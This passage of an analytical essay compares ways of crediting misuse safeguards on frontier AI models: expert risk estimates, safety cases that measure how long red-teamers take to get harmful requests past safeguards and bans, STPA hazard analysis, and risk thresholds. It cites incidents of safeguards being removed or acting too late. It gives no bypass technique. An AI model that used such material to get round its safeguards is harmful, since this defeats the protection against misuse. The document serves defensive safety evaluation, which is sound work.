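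As a rough calculation, if all the added risk came through hosted models whose guard had a PFD of 0.1, the 1.0% would fall to about 0.24%. That is a useful reduction, but the range around the 1.0% spans a factor of more than 80, so uncertainty about everything else is much larger than the effect of the guard. Agreement between experts doesn't prove that they are accurate, and Righetti notes that two researchers using similar models of nuclear terrorism reached vastly different conclusions. Expert models are therefore more useful for finding the assumptions that people disagree about than for deciding how much credit a barrier deserves.

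### Safety cases that measure effort

Another approach is to measure how much work it takes to get past the safeguards. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), testers try to get a set of harmful requests answered while the developer records how long they take. The developer doesn't ban testers during this exercise, so a separate team measures how long it takes to get around a ban, and the developer adds that time to the total.

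The developer then asks how many people would persist that long. If a novice's project took 100 hours with an unprotected model, and the safeguards added 200, only people willing to spend 300 hours would finish. Suppose 40% of those who start would spend at least 100 hours and 10% would spend at least 300. The safeguards would then cut the number who finish to a quarter. These figures are invented, but the method suits human attackers better than a PFD because it treats them as people who weigh effort against a goal.

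Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, and say that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. They assume a fixed number of attempts a year, so their model leaves out displacement and deterrence. They also assume each attempt lasts at least two weeks. In one simulation, the safeguards collapse completely and the risk takes three months to pass the acceptable limit, so a response within one month would come in time. An AI agent that can do most of the work in an evening would shorten those three months considerably, and the paper leaves such fast threats as an open question.

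They also argue that the safeguards will stay in place, citing the developer's procedures and a judgment that outsiders are unlikely to remove them. At Anthropic, however, an internal setting removed safeguards from the contractor platforms, with no outsider involved. To show that safeguards will stay in place, a real safety case would need test results from every system, which the rules for auditing a barrier would also require.

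Measured effort is the best of these methods for the jailbreak line. It works less well for trusted access, where a qualified scientist may need no extra time, and for stolen weights, where the attacker's effort comes before the first question to the model.

### Starting from the whole system

Leveson, whose criticism of event chains applies to bowties, helped develop an alternative called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts first identify the losses to avoid, then map who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback those controllers receive. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) explains that analysts then ask whether each control action could cause harm by not happening, by happening, by happening at the wrong time, or by lasting too long or not long enough.

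Blocking a harmful answer is one such action, and it did not happen on the contractor platforms. Blocking can do harm when it stops legitimate research and drives scientists to seek exemptions. It came too late when a software error let a model keep writing after the classifier had flagged the answer. It could end too soon if an account stayed exempt after the user's project finished. Anthropic's safety staff also received no flags from the contractor platforms. An analyst drawing that connection on the map of information would have had to ask where the flags went.

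Mylius cites a pilot of STPA at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose repair would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The pilot concerned the reliability of online services, so it is only indirect evidence that STPA would help with biological misuse. STPA also produces no probabilities, so it can't determine whether a barrier deserves a factor of ten or two. It is most useful here before the credit table is drawn up, to find missing lines and barriers that depend on each other.

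### What to compare the result with

None of these methods determines how much risk is acceptable. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that limits for misuse should depend on expected harm and account for how the developer releases the model. Aviation has had such limits for decades. Murray and colleagues cite the American rule that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. AI has no equivalent, and the ranges in Righetti's model are so wide that a developer could satisfy or exceed almost any limit by choosing a different estimate.

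A reviewer can avoid part of this problem by setting some requirements that don't depend on an estimate. Touzet and colleagues found that all five fields they looked at, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, combine probabilities with fixed requirements for unacceptable events. They argue that AI is too opaque for strong guarantees about a model's behavior. But a fixed requirement can apply to the system around the model, such as a rule that service stops whenever the guard fails its test, whatever the calculated risk.
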